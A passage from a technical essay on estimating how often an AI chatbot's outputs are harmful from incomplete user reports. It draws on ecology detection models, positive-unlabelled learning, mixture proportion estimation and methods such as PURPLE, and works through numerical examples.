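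The larger problem is that constant e1 and e0 make x a shadow variable. The theorem doesn't mention an exclusion restriction, but the model contains one. With reviewed reports, this restriction is strong enough to make the logistic curve unnecessary. Dividing the two shares by their reporting probabilities gives π(x) and 1 − π(x), which must add up to 1:

r1(x)/e1 + r0(x)/e0 = 1

Two values of x with different harm rates give two such equations, which determine e1 and e0. The logistic curve is needed only because nobody has reviewed the reports. None of the features considered earlier, such as language or topic, is a safe choice for x.

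*Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) lets the misreporting probabilities vary between people and calculates bounds instead of a single answer. The standard method, from a 1998 paper by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, assumes that these probabilities don't vary. In the 2024 paper's simulations, the bounds remained reliable when misreporting varied. The bounds become narrower when two instruments are available.

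### A dispute among ecologists

Ecologists have argued for years over the same product of two probabilities. The chance of recording a species on one visit to a site is the chance that it lives there multiplied by the chance that the surveyor detects it if it does. Ecologists traditionally separate the two by visiting each site several times, which works if no animals arrive or leave between visits. Subhash Lele, Péter Sólymos and others proposed in 2012 that one visit could be enough, given suitable data on what affects presence and detection.

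Sólymos and Lele (2015), in *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods*, explain that their method depends on a condition that Lele and Jonah Keim published in 2006. A family of curves meets the condition if no curve in it is a constant multiple of another. Loosely, at least one feature must be continuous, and the logarithm of the curve must be nonlinear in a way that involves every unknown coefficient. At least one of the two factors must meet the condition. The two factors also must not depend on exactly the same features, or we can't tell which is which.

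An exponential curve fails because doubling e^(a + bx) gives another exponential curve with a larger a. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (Fithian, Elith and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with trees. If there were twice as many trees and people were half as likely to record each one, the records would look the same. When both factors are exponential, the data determine only the sum of the two intercepts. If a feature affects both factors, the data also determine only the sum of its two slopes.

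A logistic curve meets the condition because its slope on a logarithmic scale, b × (1 − π(x)), depends on its level. The slope is close to b when harm is rare and falls toward zero as harm approaches 100%. An analyst who sees this flattening can work out the harm rate, even if users report only a constant, unknown fraction of the harm.

These results depend on knowing the curve. In *Estimates from non-replicated population surveys rely on critical assumptions* (2015), Jonas Knape and Fränzi Korner-Nievergelt found that simulated estimates of abundance varied widely and were sensitive to the choice of curve. The next table shows how large the effect could be for AI reports. In it, traffic is split equally between three values of a feature that does not affect reporting.

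| Feature value | Confirmed cases | Harm rate if the curve is logistic (e1 = 0.5%) | Harm rate if the curve is probit (e1 ≈ 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026% | 5.3% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 0.050% | 10% | 0.62% |
| 3 | 0.091% | 18.2% | 1.13% |

Both columns fit the confirmed cases, but the average harm rate is 11% in one and 0.7% in the other. At a fourth feature value, the two models would predict shares of about 0.154% and 0.158%. An analyst with enough reports could detect that gap, but a slight change in reporting at the fourth value could also produce it.

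### The scaled logistic counterexample

The critics' main counterexample is a logistic curve multiplied by an unknown constant. Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's users never report anything, and that the other 10% report harmful outputs according to a logistic curve. Then

e1(x) = 0.1 × L(c + dx)

The confirmed reports would be the same if harm were a tenth as common and every user followed the logistic reporting curve. An analyst who assumes an ordinary logistic curve for reporting but lets the harm curve be scaled would therefore underestimate the harm rate tenfold. If harm were known to follow an unscaled logistic curve, the analyst could in principle recover the missing factor of ten from where the harm curve levels off. But the harm curve can also level off below 100%, for example if a filter blocks a fixed share of harmful replies however risky the conversation becomes.

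Sólymos and Lele accept the mathematics but deny that it matters much in practice. Their best argument is that every statistical method fails under some conditions, so what matters is how often those conditions occur. Ecologists abandon repeated visits because animals do move between visits, but Sólymos and Lele know of no published study that preferred a scaled logistic curve for detection. They also object that the critics offer no mechanism that would produce one. Adding squared and cubic terms to a logistic curve also gives a wide range of shapes that meet the condition. Sólymos and Lele show by simulation that a well-known method using repeated visits is also biased under scaling, so switching to it would not solve the problem.

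They also concede that the method may need very large samples if the curve is only slightly nonlinear on a logarithmic scale. They call estimation from single-visit yes-or-no data extremely difficult, and acknowledge that their technique for stabilising it lacks a strong theoretical basis. When they simulated detection with a scaling constant of 0.5, the single-visit method estimated about half the true abundance. To check for scaling, they propose collecting additional data at some sites, where trained staff record how far away each bird is.

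Knape and Korner-Nievergelt (2016), in *On assumptions behind estimates of abundance from counts at multiple sites*, reply that a partially scaled curve causes the same problem even if it covers the full range from 0 to 1, so showing that detection is sometimes certain does not rule the problem out. They conclude that counts from single visits contain "essentially no information" about absolute abundance and that reliable estimates need more direct data on detection. This claim is stronger than saying that the level is never identifiable. The level is identifiable under an exactly known logistic curve, but the information comes from the curve and not from the surveyor's observations about missed animals.

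Other critics, Fithian and Hastie (2013), reached a similar conclusion from museum collections and other lists of sightings. *Finite-Sample Equivalence in Statistical Models for Presence-Only Data* shows that in a popular model for such lists, the fitted intercept reflects only the number of records. The lists can at best show where a species is relatively common, and only if people are equally likely to record it everywhere or the analysis adjusts for the difference. Fithian and colleagues later estimated that people were about 10,000 times more likely to record a eucalypt near Sydney than in rugged inland areas.

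In *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence* (2022), Wang, Samarasekara and Stone tested Lele and Keim's method on curves from Sólymos and Lele's own paper. The method often performed poorly, even though these curves meet the condition. Wang and colleagues also cite an analysis by Hastie and Fithian showing that the method fails when the true curve is nearly but not exactly logistic. They prefer to use places where the probability of presence is already known, which is similar to looking for AI outputs that are certain to be harmful.

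The critics have the stronger argument when the data are user reports. Many users never press the report button, which puts a fixed ceiling on the chance of a report, whereas Sólymos and Lele could reasonably ask why a surveyor's chance of detecting a bird would have one. They show that the ceiling can be estimated if it varies with a recorded feature and the curves meet their condition. A provider might know, for instance, that phone users report more often than website users. But it would also need to know the form of that relationship, and it has no direct observations of unreported harmful outputs to check it against.

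### How many reports rare harm would require

The rarer harm is, the less a logistic curve flattens, and the less the reports reveal about its level. Fithian and colleagues note that logistic and exponential curves roughly coincide when probabilities are close to zero. The following order-of-magnitude calculation is original and not a published result. It starts from an exact way of writing the logistic harm curve:

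π(x) = e^(a + bx) × (1 − π(x))

If users report a constant share e1 of harmful outputs, the share of confirmed cases is

r1(x) = e1 × e^a × e^(bx) × (1 − π(x))

In the first three factors, e1 and e^a appear only as a product, so halving one and doubling the other leaves those factors unchanged. Only the last factor makes it possible to estimate them separately, and it differs from 1 by π(x). When the harm rate is 0.1%, the only evidence about its level is therefore a departure of about 0.1% from an exponential curve.

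A count of n confirmed reports has a relative sampling error of about 1/√n. Detecting a departure as small as π requires an error no larger than π, so n must be at least about 1/π². This means 10,000 confirmed reports for a harm rate of 1%, a million for 0.1%, and 100 million for 0.01%. In the running example, where 0.05% of conversations become confirmed cases, a million confirmed reports would require 2 billion conversations, or 200 times the example's traffic. These figures assume that harm is about equally rare throughout the traffic. A feature that singled out conversations with a much higher harm rate would reduce the number of reports required.

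The calculation is optimistic in other respects, because the analyst also has to estimate the curve's height and slope from the same reports. Suppose traffic is split equally between three groups, and the odds of harm double from each group to the next. In one model, the harm rates are about 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.2%, and users report 50% of the harm. In the other, harm is ten times as common and users report 5% of it. Once the analyst matches the overall level and slope, the models differ only in how far the middle group's share of confirmed cases exceeds the geometric mean of the other two groups' shares. It exceeds it by 0.02% in the first model and 0.24% in the second.

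With 5,000 confirmed reports, the sampling error in this comparison is about 3.4%, some 15 times the difference between the models. The error shrinks to the size of the difference at about 1.2 million reports. Distinguishing a harm rate of about 0.1% from one of about 1% by two standard errors takes nearly 5 million.

Even then, the answer is right only if the reporting rate is almost exactly constant. Suppose the first model is true, except that users report 50.11% of harmful outputs in the middle group and 50% in the others. With unlimited data, an analyst who assumed constant reporting would still conclude that harm was about ten times as common as it is.

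In the double logistic model, the reporting curve flattens too, but this flattening shows how often users report harm only if the curve has no unknown ceiling. If users report 20% of harmful outputs at one end of the range and 80% at the other, detecting the flattening would take far fewer reports, even when harm is rare. However, a group of users who never report creates an unknown ceiling. Only the flattening of the harm curve can then determine the harm rate, and the estimate of 1/π² reports applies again.

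A probit harm curve doesn't become exponential at low rates, so estimating the harm rate with one seems to take fewer reports. In the three-group example, about 50,000 reports would reduce the sampling error to the size of the difference between harm rates of 0.1% and 1%, compared with 1.2 million for a logistic curve. The lower number applies only if harm follows a probit curve, which a provider that sees only confirmed reports can't independently check.

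## Results that rely on outputs known to be harmful

An analyst who doesn't trust an assumed curve can look for a group of outputs known to be harmful. The share of that group with a confirmed report is the group's reporting probability. If users report other harmful outputs equally often, the harm rate is r1, the share of all outputs with a confirmed report, divided by this probability.

The idea comes from research on positive-unlabelled data. If the analyst treats only the 5,000 confirmed reports as labelled, they don't need to assume anything about how often users report harmless outputs.

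### The largest possible share of harm

Let F be the distribution of recorded features among all outputs, H the distribution among harmful outputs and G the distribution among harmless ones. Then

F = (1 − κ)G + κH

Here κ is this literature's symbol for the harm rate π, and estimating it from samples of F and H is called mixture proportion estimation. Nobody has a sample of G, but the provider's log supplies a sample of F. Confirmed reports supply a sample of H if they are a fair sample of harmful outputs, which we assume for now.

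Without one, κ is not unique. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, explain that any δ between 0 and κ gives another valid split:

F = (1 − κ + δ)G′ + (κ − δ)H

G′ mixes G and H in the ratio 1 − κ to δ. In effect, the analyst has counted some typical harmful outputs as harmless and cannot detect the mistake from F and H.

The data do set an upper limit on the harm rate, κ. Let f(x) be the share of all outputs that have features x, and h(x) the share of harmful outputs that have them. Harmful outputs with features x make up κh(x) of all outputs, which cannot exceed f(x), so κ is at most f(x)/h(x) at every x. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) show in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that the smallest of these ratios is exactly the largest harm rate consistent with f and h.

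This largest share is the true harm rate if G cannot be written as a mixture of H and some other distribution. Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced this condition in 2010 and called it irreducibility of G with respect to H. A pure region, where every output is harmful, guarantees irreducibility because G has no outputs there, while any mixture containing H would have some.

Suppose 250,000 of the 10 million conversations are harmful, though the provider doesn't know this, and users report 2% of the harmful ones. Some conversations display an image from a list of known illegal images, and all of those conversations are harmful.

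| | Listed image | Medical advice | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,980,000 |
| Harmful conversations (unknown) | 20,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 |
| Confirmed reports | 400 | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| Share of all conversations, f | 0.2% | 10% | 89.8% |
| Share of confirmed reports, h | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| f/h | 2.5% | 31% | 150% |

The smallest ratio, 2.5%, is the true harm rate. A rate of 3% is impossible because harmful conversations with a listed image would then make up 3% × 8% = 0.24% of all conversations, but only 0.2% of conversations contain such an image. The analyst needs to know that one of the groups is pure, but not which one.

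### When harmless outputs resemble harmful ones

If irreducibility fails, the estimate is too high. Let β be the largest possible share of H in G. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) show in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* that the method returns κ + (1 − κ)β instead of κ. Even a small β matters when harm is rare. If the true harm rate κ is 2.5% and β is also 2.5%, the estimate is about 4.9%, almost double the true rate.

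This can happen with classifier scores. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves with the same spread but different averages, G is irreducible, because the highest scores come almost entirely from harmful outputs. If the harmless scores are more spread out, the most extreme scores also come from harmless outputs. Suppose harmful scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and harmless scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Then β is about 11%, and the method gives an estimate of 13.4% when the true harm rate is 2.5%. If the harmful average were 6, the estimate would be 2.6%.

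Yao and colleagues point out that irreducibility is hard to check because nobody observes G. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) also treats it as an assumption that the data can't directly test.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) replaces the irreducibility assumption with outside knowledge of how common harm is in some region. Its theorems follow from Bayes' rule, which gives π(x) × f(x)/h(x) = κ at every x where harm occurs. If the analyst replaces π(x) with an upper limit on the probability of harm, the product is at least κ at each of these points, and its smallest value equals κ if the limit is exact for at least one kind of harmful output.

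Suppose the image matching is imperfect, so that only 12,000 of the 20,000 matches are harmful, while the overall harm rate is still 2.5%. Users report 240 of the 12,000, and the ratio f/h for this group rises to 4.2%. An analyst who knows that 60% of matches are harmful multiplies 4.2% by 0.6 and gets the correct rate of 2.5%. An analyst who knows only that at most 80% are harmful gets 3.3%, which is closer but still too high.

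The theorem also needs a representative sample of harmful outputs. When Zhu and colleagues apply their method to under-reported health conditions, they estimate the share of people who report a condition, not the share who have it. An AI provider can already get the equivalent figure, the share of outputs reported as harmful, from its log.

Yao and colleagues propose a correction that needs no outside knowledge. It adds the outputs that most resemble H to the sample of H before estimating the share. Zhu and colleagues prove that the practical version of this method underestimates the share when irreducibility does hold. Since nobody can check irreducibility, an analyst can't tell whether the correction has helped.

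### Reporting that varies with recorded features

Treating confirmed reports as a fair sample of H assumes that e1 is the same at every x, which researchers call "selected completely at random". *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey, describes this assumption as the basis of most methods. A weaker assumption, "selected at random", allows the reporting probability to vary with the recorded features, so it becomes e1(x). The names are misleading because only positive cases can receive a label, so such data are always missing not at random, as *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) notes.

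If e1(x) can vary in any way, the analyst again can't tell rare harm from rare reporting. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, therefore assume that labelling depends on only some of the features. They divide the data by those features, so that the labelling probability is constant within each part. The analyst can then tell rare harm from rare reporting if each part contains a region where every case is positive, a condition they call local certainty. In their example of a classifier for commercial web pages, any page with a "buy" button is commercial, whichever features influenced the labeller.

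For AI reports, suppose e1 depends only on the platform. Phone users report 5% of listed images and file 3,000 confirmed reports in total, which implies 60,000 harmful conversations. Website users report 1% of listed images and file 2,000 confirmed reports in total, which implies 200,000. Together, these 260,000 harmful conversations give a harm rate of 2.6%.

This calculation assumes that, on each platform, users report a listed image exactly as often as any other harmful output. This exclusion restriction makes the image match a shadow variable. With dismissed reports, a shadow variable can identify the harm rate without a pure region, but only if e0 is also constant, an assumption that a pure region makes unnecessary.

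*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) offers a test of whether e1 is constant. The test ranks unlabelled cases by how closely they resemble labelled ones, then adds enough of the top-ranked cases to the labelled ones to reach the expected number of positives. It then checks whether the labelled cases look like a random draw from this combined group. The test detected various departures from constant labelling in the paper's experiments, but it requires the overall share of positives, so a provider would need to know the harm rate to run it. The ranking would also leave out rarely reported harms if they look unlike the confirmed cases. A provider with two pure regions can more simply compare their reporting rates; a difference would show that e1 is not constant.

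Another problem is that estimation errors can be large relative to a low harm rate. Bekker and Davis compared nine methods on data with constant labelling, where positives made up between 10% and 76% of cases. The most accurate method was wrong by an average of 8 percentage points. On simulated gamma-ray data, the correction by Zhu and colleagues reduced one method's average error from 4.5 to 1.3 points. Even an error of 1.3 points would be about half of a 2.5% harm rate.

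### When users report severe harms more often

Suppose users report severe harms more readily than mild ones, and the recorded features partly reveal severity. Let hR(x) be the share of confirmed reports with features x, and let e1 without the (x) be the average reporting probability across all harmful outputs. The survey by Bekker and Davis gives the relationship:

hR(x) = [e1(x) / e1] × h(x)

The confirmed reports are a tilted version of H, with too many of the harms that users report readily and too few of the others. An analyst who mistakes hR for h calculates the wrong ratio. Since κh(x) = π(x)f(x) and r1 = κe1, that ratio is

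f(x) / hR(x) = r1 / [π(x) × e1(x)]

The method returns the smallest value of this ratio, which occurs where π(x) × e1(x) is highest. The maximum of π(x) is 1, and the maximum of e1(x) is e_max. If the pure region includes the harms that users report most, both factors reach their maximum at the same x, and the estimate is r1/e_max. If only confirmed reports count as reports, this equals P(R = 1)/e_max.

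The true harm rate is r1/e1, so the estimate is too low by a factor of e_max/e1. If users report 2% of harmful outputs on average but 20% of the most reported kind, the estimate is a tenth of the true rate.

The next table changes which harms users report. It keeps the 250,000 harmful conversations and 5,000 confirmed reports from the earlier example, and every listed image is harmful.

| | Confirmed: listed image | Confirmed: medical advice | Confirmed: everything else | e1 for listed images | Estimated harm rate |
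|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users report all harms equally | 400 | 1,600 | 3,000 | 2% | 2.5% |
| Users report listed images most | 4,000 | 400 | 600 | 20% | 0.25% |
| Users report listed images least | 100 | 2,000 | 2,900 | 0.5% | 10% |

In the second row, the estimate of 0.25% is still a valid lower bound, and it is five times the minimum of 0.05% that holds without any assumptions. In the third row, where most people who received a listed image had asked for it, the estimate is four times the true rate.

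In the same formula, π(x) × e1(x) is the share of outputs with features x that have a confirmed report, so the method divides r1 by the highest such share in any group. The result is a lower bound whenever that highest share is at least e1. This holds if there is a pure region where users report outputs at least as often as they report the average harmful output. The analyst needs to know only which of these two reporting probabilities is higher, not their values.

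Without a pure region, the bound can fail even if users report severe harms most often. Suppose users report 20% of the worst harms, but those harms make up at most 5% of any group the features can distinguish. The highest confirmed share might then be 1%, and the estimate would be 5%, twice the true rate. The overestimate from an impure region and the underestimate from tilted reports could also cancel out, but the provider could not tell whether they had.

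The survey by Bekker and Davis describes an assumption, called the "probabilistic gap", that would make the lower bound valid. It holds that positive cases that resemble negative ones are less likely to be labeled. For AI outputs, this would mean that e1(x) rises with π(x), so any pure region would have the highest reporting probability. The assumption is plausible for harms that shock people, but much less so for blatant harms that users request.

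Searching many small groups for the highest confirmed share pushes the estimate down, because a small group can have a high share by chance. If 2 of the 10 conversations in a group happen to have confirmed reports, the group's confirmed share is 20% and the estimate is 0.25%, whatever the usual reporting probability is. This makes the lower bound less informative, but it is usually still valid.

### Do AI outputs have pure regions?

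Sanderson and Scott argue that most classes contain some unmistakable members. Some handwritten sevens, for example, are too clear to be any other digit. Harmful AI outputs probably include unmistakable cases too. If the definition counts every copy of a known illegal image as harmful, exact matches form a pure region, where every output is harmful. Verbatim passages from a weapons manual could form another, but only if the definition also covers replies that quote a passage to a moderator or researcher.

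Contested advice is different because a dose that is safe for one patient may injure another, and the log may not record which patient was asking. Even if most answers of a certain kind are dangerous, some will be harmless, and the method will overestimate the harm rate by counting them as harmful. Sexualised images of real people have a similar problem if the definition of harm depends on consent, which the image doesn't show. Image generators also mostly produce new pictures, which won't match any on a list of known images.

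A provider that can automatically recognise a pure region (a set of outputs that are all harmful) will usually block those outputs, leaving few to study. It could still search old logs for material that it learned to recognise only later, and check how often users reported it. But the reporting rate for known illegal images is little help in estimating the rate for false medical claims. A pure region of the same type of harm would be a safer guide. Outputs that are certain to be harmful also tend to be blatant, which affects whether people report them.

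Recording more features makes pure regions easier to find but can make the tilt worse. If x includes the whole transcript, and reviewers judge harm from the transcript alone, each transcript is either always harmful or never harmful. Every harmful output then lies in a pure region, so irreducibility holds automatically. But e_max becomes the reporting probability of the transcript most likely to be reported. If that is close to 100%, the estimate falls to about 0.05%, the rate the provider already had from counting its confirmed reports.

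### What recent papers assume about reporting

In 2022, Furmańczyk and colleagues described constant labelling as an unrealistic assumption made by almost all existing methods. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still calls it standard. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) makes a model with this assumption identifiable without a pure region, by restricting the shape of the ratio between the two groups' feature distributions. It warns that the usual linear form can give poor estimates if it is wrong.

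Papers that let the labelling probability vary need other information to replace the assumption that it is constant. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026), which concerns medical outcomes, describes a solution in which labelling depends on fewer features than the outcome does. In *PUe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the overall share of positives as known. This may be reasonable for their aim of training a better classifier, but it means the method cannot be used to estimate an unknown harm rate. They also show that estimates of the labelling probabilities cannot be completely unbiased.

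*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) allows labelling to vary in any way, as long as every kind of positive case has some chance of being labelled. Harmful images that users request and nobody ever reports would break that requirement. The method also needs a confidence score for each labelled case, which is the probability that a case with those features is positive. For AI reports, this score is π(x), the share of similar outputs that are harmful, not a reviewer's certainty about the reported output.

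Accurate confidence scores would be enough to calculate the harm rate. In the second row of the last table, 0.04% of medical conversations have a confirmed report. If the analyst knows that 8% of such conversations are harmful, then 0.5% of the harmful ones have a confirmed report, so each report represents 200 harmful conversations. Adding up the number that each of the 5,000 reports represents gives the correct total of 250,000.

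But π(x) is what the provider was trying to find out. Kumagai and colleagues show that their method still ranks cases correctly when the confidence scores are wrong, as long as they are in the right order. The right order is not enough to estimate a harm rate, because if every score were twice as high as it should be, the ranking would be unchanged but the estimated rate would double.

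## Comparing groups and periods when the overall rate is unknown

An error that doubles every estimated harm rate leaves the ratio between two rates unchanged. Sometimes the ratio is all a provider needs, for example to learn whether harm is more common in one language than another, or whether a new model is safer than the old one. For two groups of outputs, A and B, the confirmed reports give

r1(A) / r1(B) = [π(A) / π(B)] × [e1(A) / e1(B)]

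If users report the same share of harmful outputs in both groups, the last fraction is 1 and the ratio of confirmed report rates equals the ratio of harm rates. For example, if reviewers confirm reports on 0.06% of outputs in A and 0.03% in B, harm is twice as common in A, whether users report 5% of harmful outputs or 50%.

The reports need to be reviewed for false alarms before the groups are compared, because false alarms don't cancel out of the ratio between report rates. Suppose 2% of outputs in group A and 1% in group B are harmful, and users in both groups report 5% of harmful outputs and 0.45% of harmless ones. Group A then produces only 1.09 times as many reports per output as group B, although its harm rate is twice as high.

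### Letting groups differ in how often they report

Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, developed a method called PURPLE for groups that differ in their reporting. The name stands for Positive Unlabeled Relative Prevalence Estimator, and the method estimates how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, even when nobody can say how common it is in either. Applied to AI reports, it makes three assumptions:

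- Reports are never false, which a provider can arrange by keeping only the confirmed ones.
- Within a group, users report every harmful output with the same probability, whatever its features.
- Outputs with the same features are equally likely to be harmful in every group.

The share of outputs with features x in group g that become confirmed cases is then

r1(x, g) = π(x) × e1(g)

Without an assumed curve, this product gives the relative values of π(x) at different x, but not their overall level. The analyst averages these relative values over each group's traffic and divides one average by the other, which cancels the unknown level.

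The next table gives an example with two platforms.

| | Phone app | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations about medicine | 50% | 10% |
| Confirmed cases among medical conversations | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Confirmed cases among other conversations | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Confirmed cases among all conversations | 0.25% | 0.026% |

Confirmed cases are 9.6 times as common on the phone app as on the website. On both platforms, confirmed cases are four times as common in medical conversations as in others. If we score other conversations as 1 and medical ones as 4, the average is 2.5 on the phone app and 1.3 on the website, so harm is 1.9 times as common on the phone app. PURPLE attributes the rest of the difference to phone users reporting harm five times as often.

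Shanmugam and Pierson first tested PURPLE on simulated data, where they knew the true ratio. PURPLE recovered that ratio whether or not the features perfectly separated positive cases from negative ones. A method that relies on there being a region of the feature space where every case is positive did well only when the separation was perfect. They then took real symptoms from about 450,000 hospital visits and simulated which patients had a condition. Some competing methods gave ratios more than four times the true value, while PURPLE stayed accurate. The comparison favours PURPLE, though, because the simulated conditions satisfied its assumptions.

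The main real application is intimate partner violence, where doctors correctly diagnose only about 25% of cases. Shanmugam and Pierson estimated that, among women admitted through a Boston-area emergency department, this violence was about twice as common for patients recorded as legally unmarried as for other patients. In *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson added a national sample of 33.1 million emergency visits. Their corrected estimates fall as income rises, as earlier research had found, whereas the raw diagnosis rates follow no consistent trend. This match with earlier research is some evidence that the correction helps, but it can't show that the estimates are the right size, because nobody knows the true ratios.

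The application closest to AI outputs uses CivilComments, a set of 448,000 comments from news sites. A comment counts as toxic if most of its annotators rated it toxic, and the features come from a language model's representation of the text. PURPLE estimated the highest rates of toxicity in comments that mention transgender, Black, Muslim or homosexual people. Among comments not labeled toxic, Shanmugam and Pierson found that a larger share of annotators had rated a comment toxic when PURPLE ranked it as most likely to be toxic. PURPLE can therefore help moderators find toxic comments that the majority vote missed. But the vote probably also catches blatant toxicity more often than subtle toxicity, and the text features help distinguish the two. That would break the assumption that features don't affect reporting within a group.

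### PURPLE's exclusion restrictions

Two of PURPLE's assumptions are exclusion restrictions. The first is that, within each group, features don't affect whether a harmful output is reported, so they act as a shadow variable. The second is that the group doesn't affect whether outputs with the same features are harmful, which makes it an instrument. None of the variables considered earlier, such as language or topic, is an obvious choice for either role.

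An analyst who accepts the restriction on features may not need PURPLE. If features don't affect e0 either, the analyst can use a shadow variable and dismissed reports to estimate the harm rate itself.

Shanmugam and Pierson propose two checks on the assumptions. One compares PURPLE's predictions of who receives a diagnosis with those of a less restricted model. If the less restricted model fits better, an assumption has failed. The other tests whether the predicted diagnosis rates match the actual ones in every group. The partner-violence data passed both checks. They acknowledge that no check can catch every failure, because nobody observes Y directly.

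Both checks miss any failure that leaves r1(x, g) as a product of one factor for the features and one for the group. The next table gives two explanations of the platform data above. Both produce exactly the same reports.

| | PURPLE's explanation | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate on the phone app: medical, other | 4%, 1% | 4%, 1% |
| Harm rate on the website: medical, other | 4%, 1% | 10%, 2.5% |
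| e1 on the phone app | 10% | 10% |
| e1 on the website | 2% | 0.8% |
| Overall harm rate on the phone app | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Overall harm rate on the website | 1.3% | 3.25% |
| Phone app's rate divided by website's | 1.9 | 0.77 |

PURPLE can detect a difference in harm only if the difference comes from recorded features. If both platforms had the same mix of topics, it would estimate a ratio of 1 even if one platform were far more dangerous.

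Shanmugam and Pierson argue that a plausible failure of this kind has limited consequences. Suppose the group with more harm overall also has more harm at every x, as the website does in the alternative. PURPLE then underestimates the ratio, so its estimate is a lower bound. In the table, it estimates the website's harm rate at 0.52 times the phone app's, below the true ratio of 1.3. They also claim that PURPLE will correctly identify the group with more harm, but in the table it wrongly identifies the phone app, because the lower bound can fall below 1 even when the true ratio is above 1. An analyst who trusted this result would direct safety work to the wrong platform.

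### Over-representation among reports

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* describes a test that needs neither features nor reviewed reports. It needs a limit on how much reporting differs between groups. The paper defines the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events, with false reports included. Because the share of people who report equals the harm rate times ρ, a group G's relative risk is

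π(G) / π = [P(R = 1 | G) / P(R = 1)] × [ρ / ρ(G)]

By Bayes' rule, the first bracket equals the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population. If this ratio is at least β, and ρ(G) is at most b times the average ρ, the group's relative risk is at least β/b. For example, if a group files 1.75 times as many reports as expected from its size, and no group's ρ is more than 25% above average, that group experiences harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

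The paper's tests check for over-representation after every new report, across many groups at once, while limiting the chance of a false alarm. One application uses American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. With β set to 2 and 29 groups defined by age and sex, the paper's preferred test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group.

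Mortgage records made it possible to check the tests against known rates of harm, using simulated complaints from rejected applicants. Harm meant that a lender refused someone with a healthy level of debt relative to income. In one simulation, 90% of applicants with healthy debt levels complained, compared with 10% of those in the worst financial position. With β at 1.2, the favoured test needed 638 reports on average to flag a group, and the flagged group's true relative risk averaged 1.70. When the pattern was reversed, so that the people with the best grounds for complaint complained least, the test needed 403 reports and the relative risk averaged 1.65. A quicker test did worse, flagging groups whose relative risk averaged only 1.05 with β at 1.6 and the reversed pattern.

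The favoured test did better than the theorem guarantees. In the reversed pattern, one group's ρ was 2.7 times the average, so even a β of 1.8 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 1.8/2.7 = 0.67, which is below average. The simulations also made the problem easier by having complaints depend only on an applicant's finances, so no group was more inclined to complain than another in the same financial position. Real groups may well differ in how readily they complain.

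The value of b has to come from outside the reports, since setting b equal to β would explain away any over-representation. *Mechanisms for Aggregated Individual Reporting Should be Established for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes that the public be able to report problems with specific AI systems through such channels. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* identifies a key open question, which is how to design these channels with reporting behaviour in mind.

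### When one group's harms are more severe

Both methods can give very misleading results when users report severe harms more often than mild ones. Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, each have a harm rate of 2%, and users report 20% of severe harms and 2% of mild ones. If all the harm in A is severe and all the harm in B is mild, reviewers confirm reports on 0.4% of outputs in A and 0.04% in B, so harm appears to be ten times as common in A.

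In this example, A supplies 91% of the confirmed reports from half of the outputs, so β is 1.82. Because b is also 1.82, A's relative risk is 1. An analyst who assumed that b was at most 1.25 would wrongly conclude that harm in A was at least 1.45 times the average.

PURPLE allows reporting rates to differ between groups, but not between types of harm. Suppose 2% of image requests and 2% of advice requests lead to harm, and the harm is severe for images and mild for advice. Images make up 90% of outputs in group A and 10% in group B, and the rest are advice. Severe harm is reported more often, so in both groups confirmed cases are ten times as common among images, and PURPLE treats images as ten times as likely to be harmful. It then estimates that harm is 4.8 times as common in A as in B, although the two rates are equal. The model still fits the reports perfectly and passes both checks.

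Comparing severe harms only with other severe harms would avoid this error and correctly show that A has far more of them. But it wouldn't help with groups that seldom report anything. If an app has no report form in Khmer, its Khmer speakers will be under-represented among the reports however often they encounter harm, so a test for over-representation will never flag them.

### Comparing two versions of a model

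Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a month, of which 100,000 are harmful, and users report 5% of the harmful ones, so reviewers confirm 5,000 reports. The provider then releases a new version that causes just as much harm but writes more convincingly, so users notice fewer errors and report only 2.5%. Confirmed reports fall to 2,500, and the new version appears to have halved the harm.

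A real improvement can also look larger than it is. Suppose the 100,000 harmful conversations consist of 20,000 blatant cases, of which users report 20%, and 80,000 subtle ones, of which they report 1.25%. If a new filter removes 12,500 of the blatant cases, confirmed reports again fall by half, from 5,000 to 2,500, but the number of harmful conversations falls by only 12.5%.

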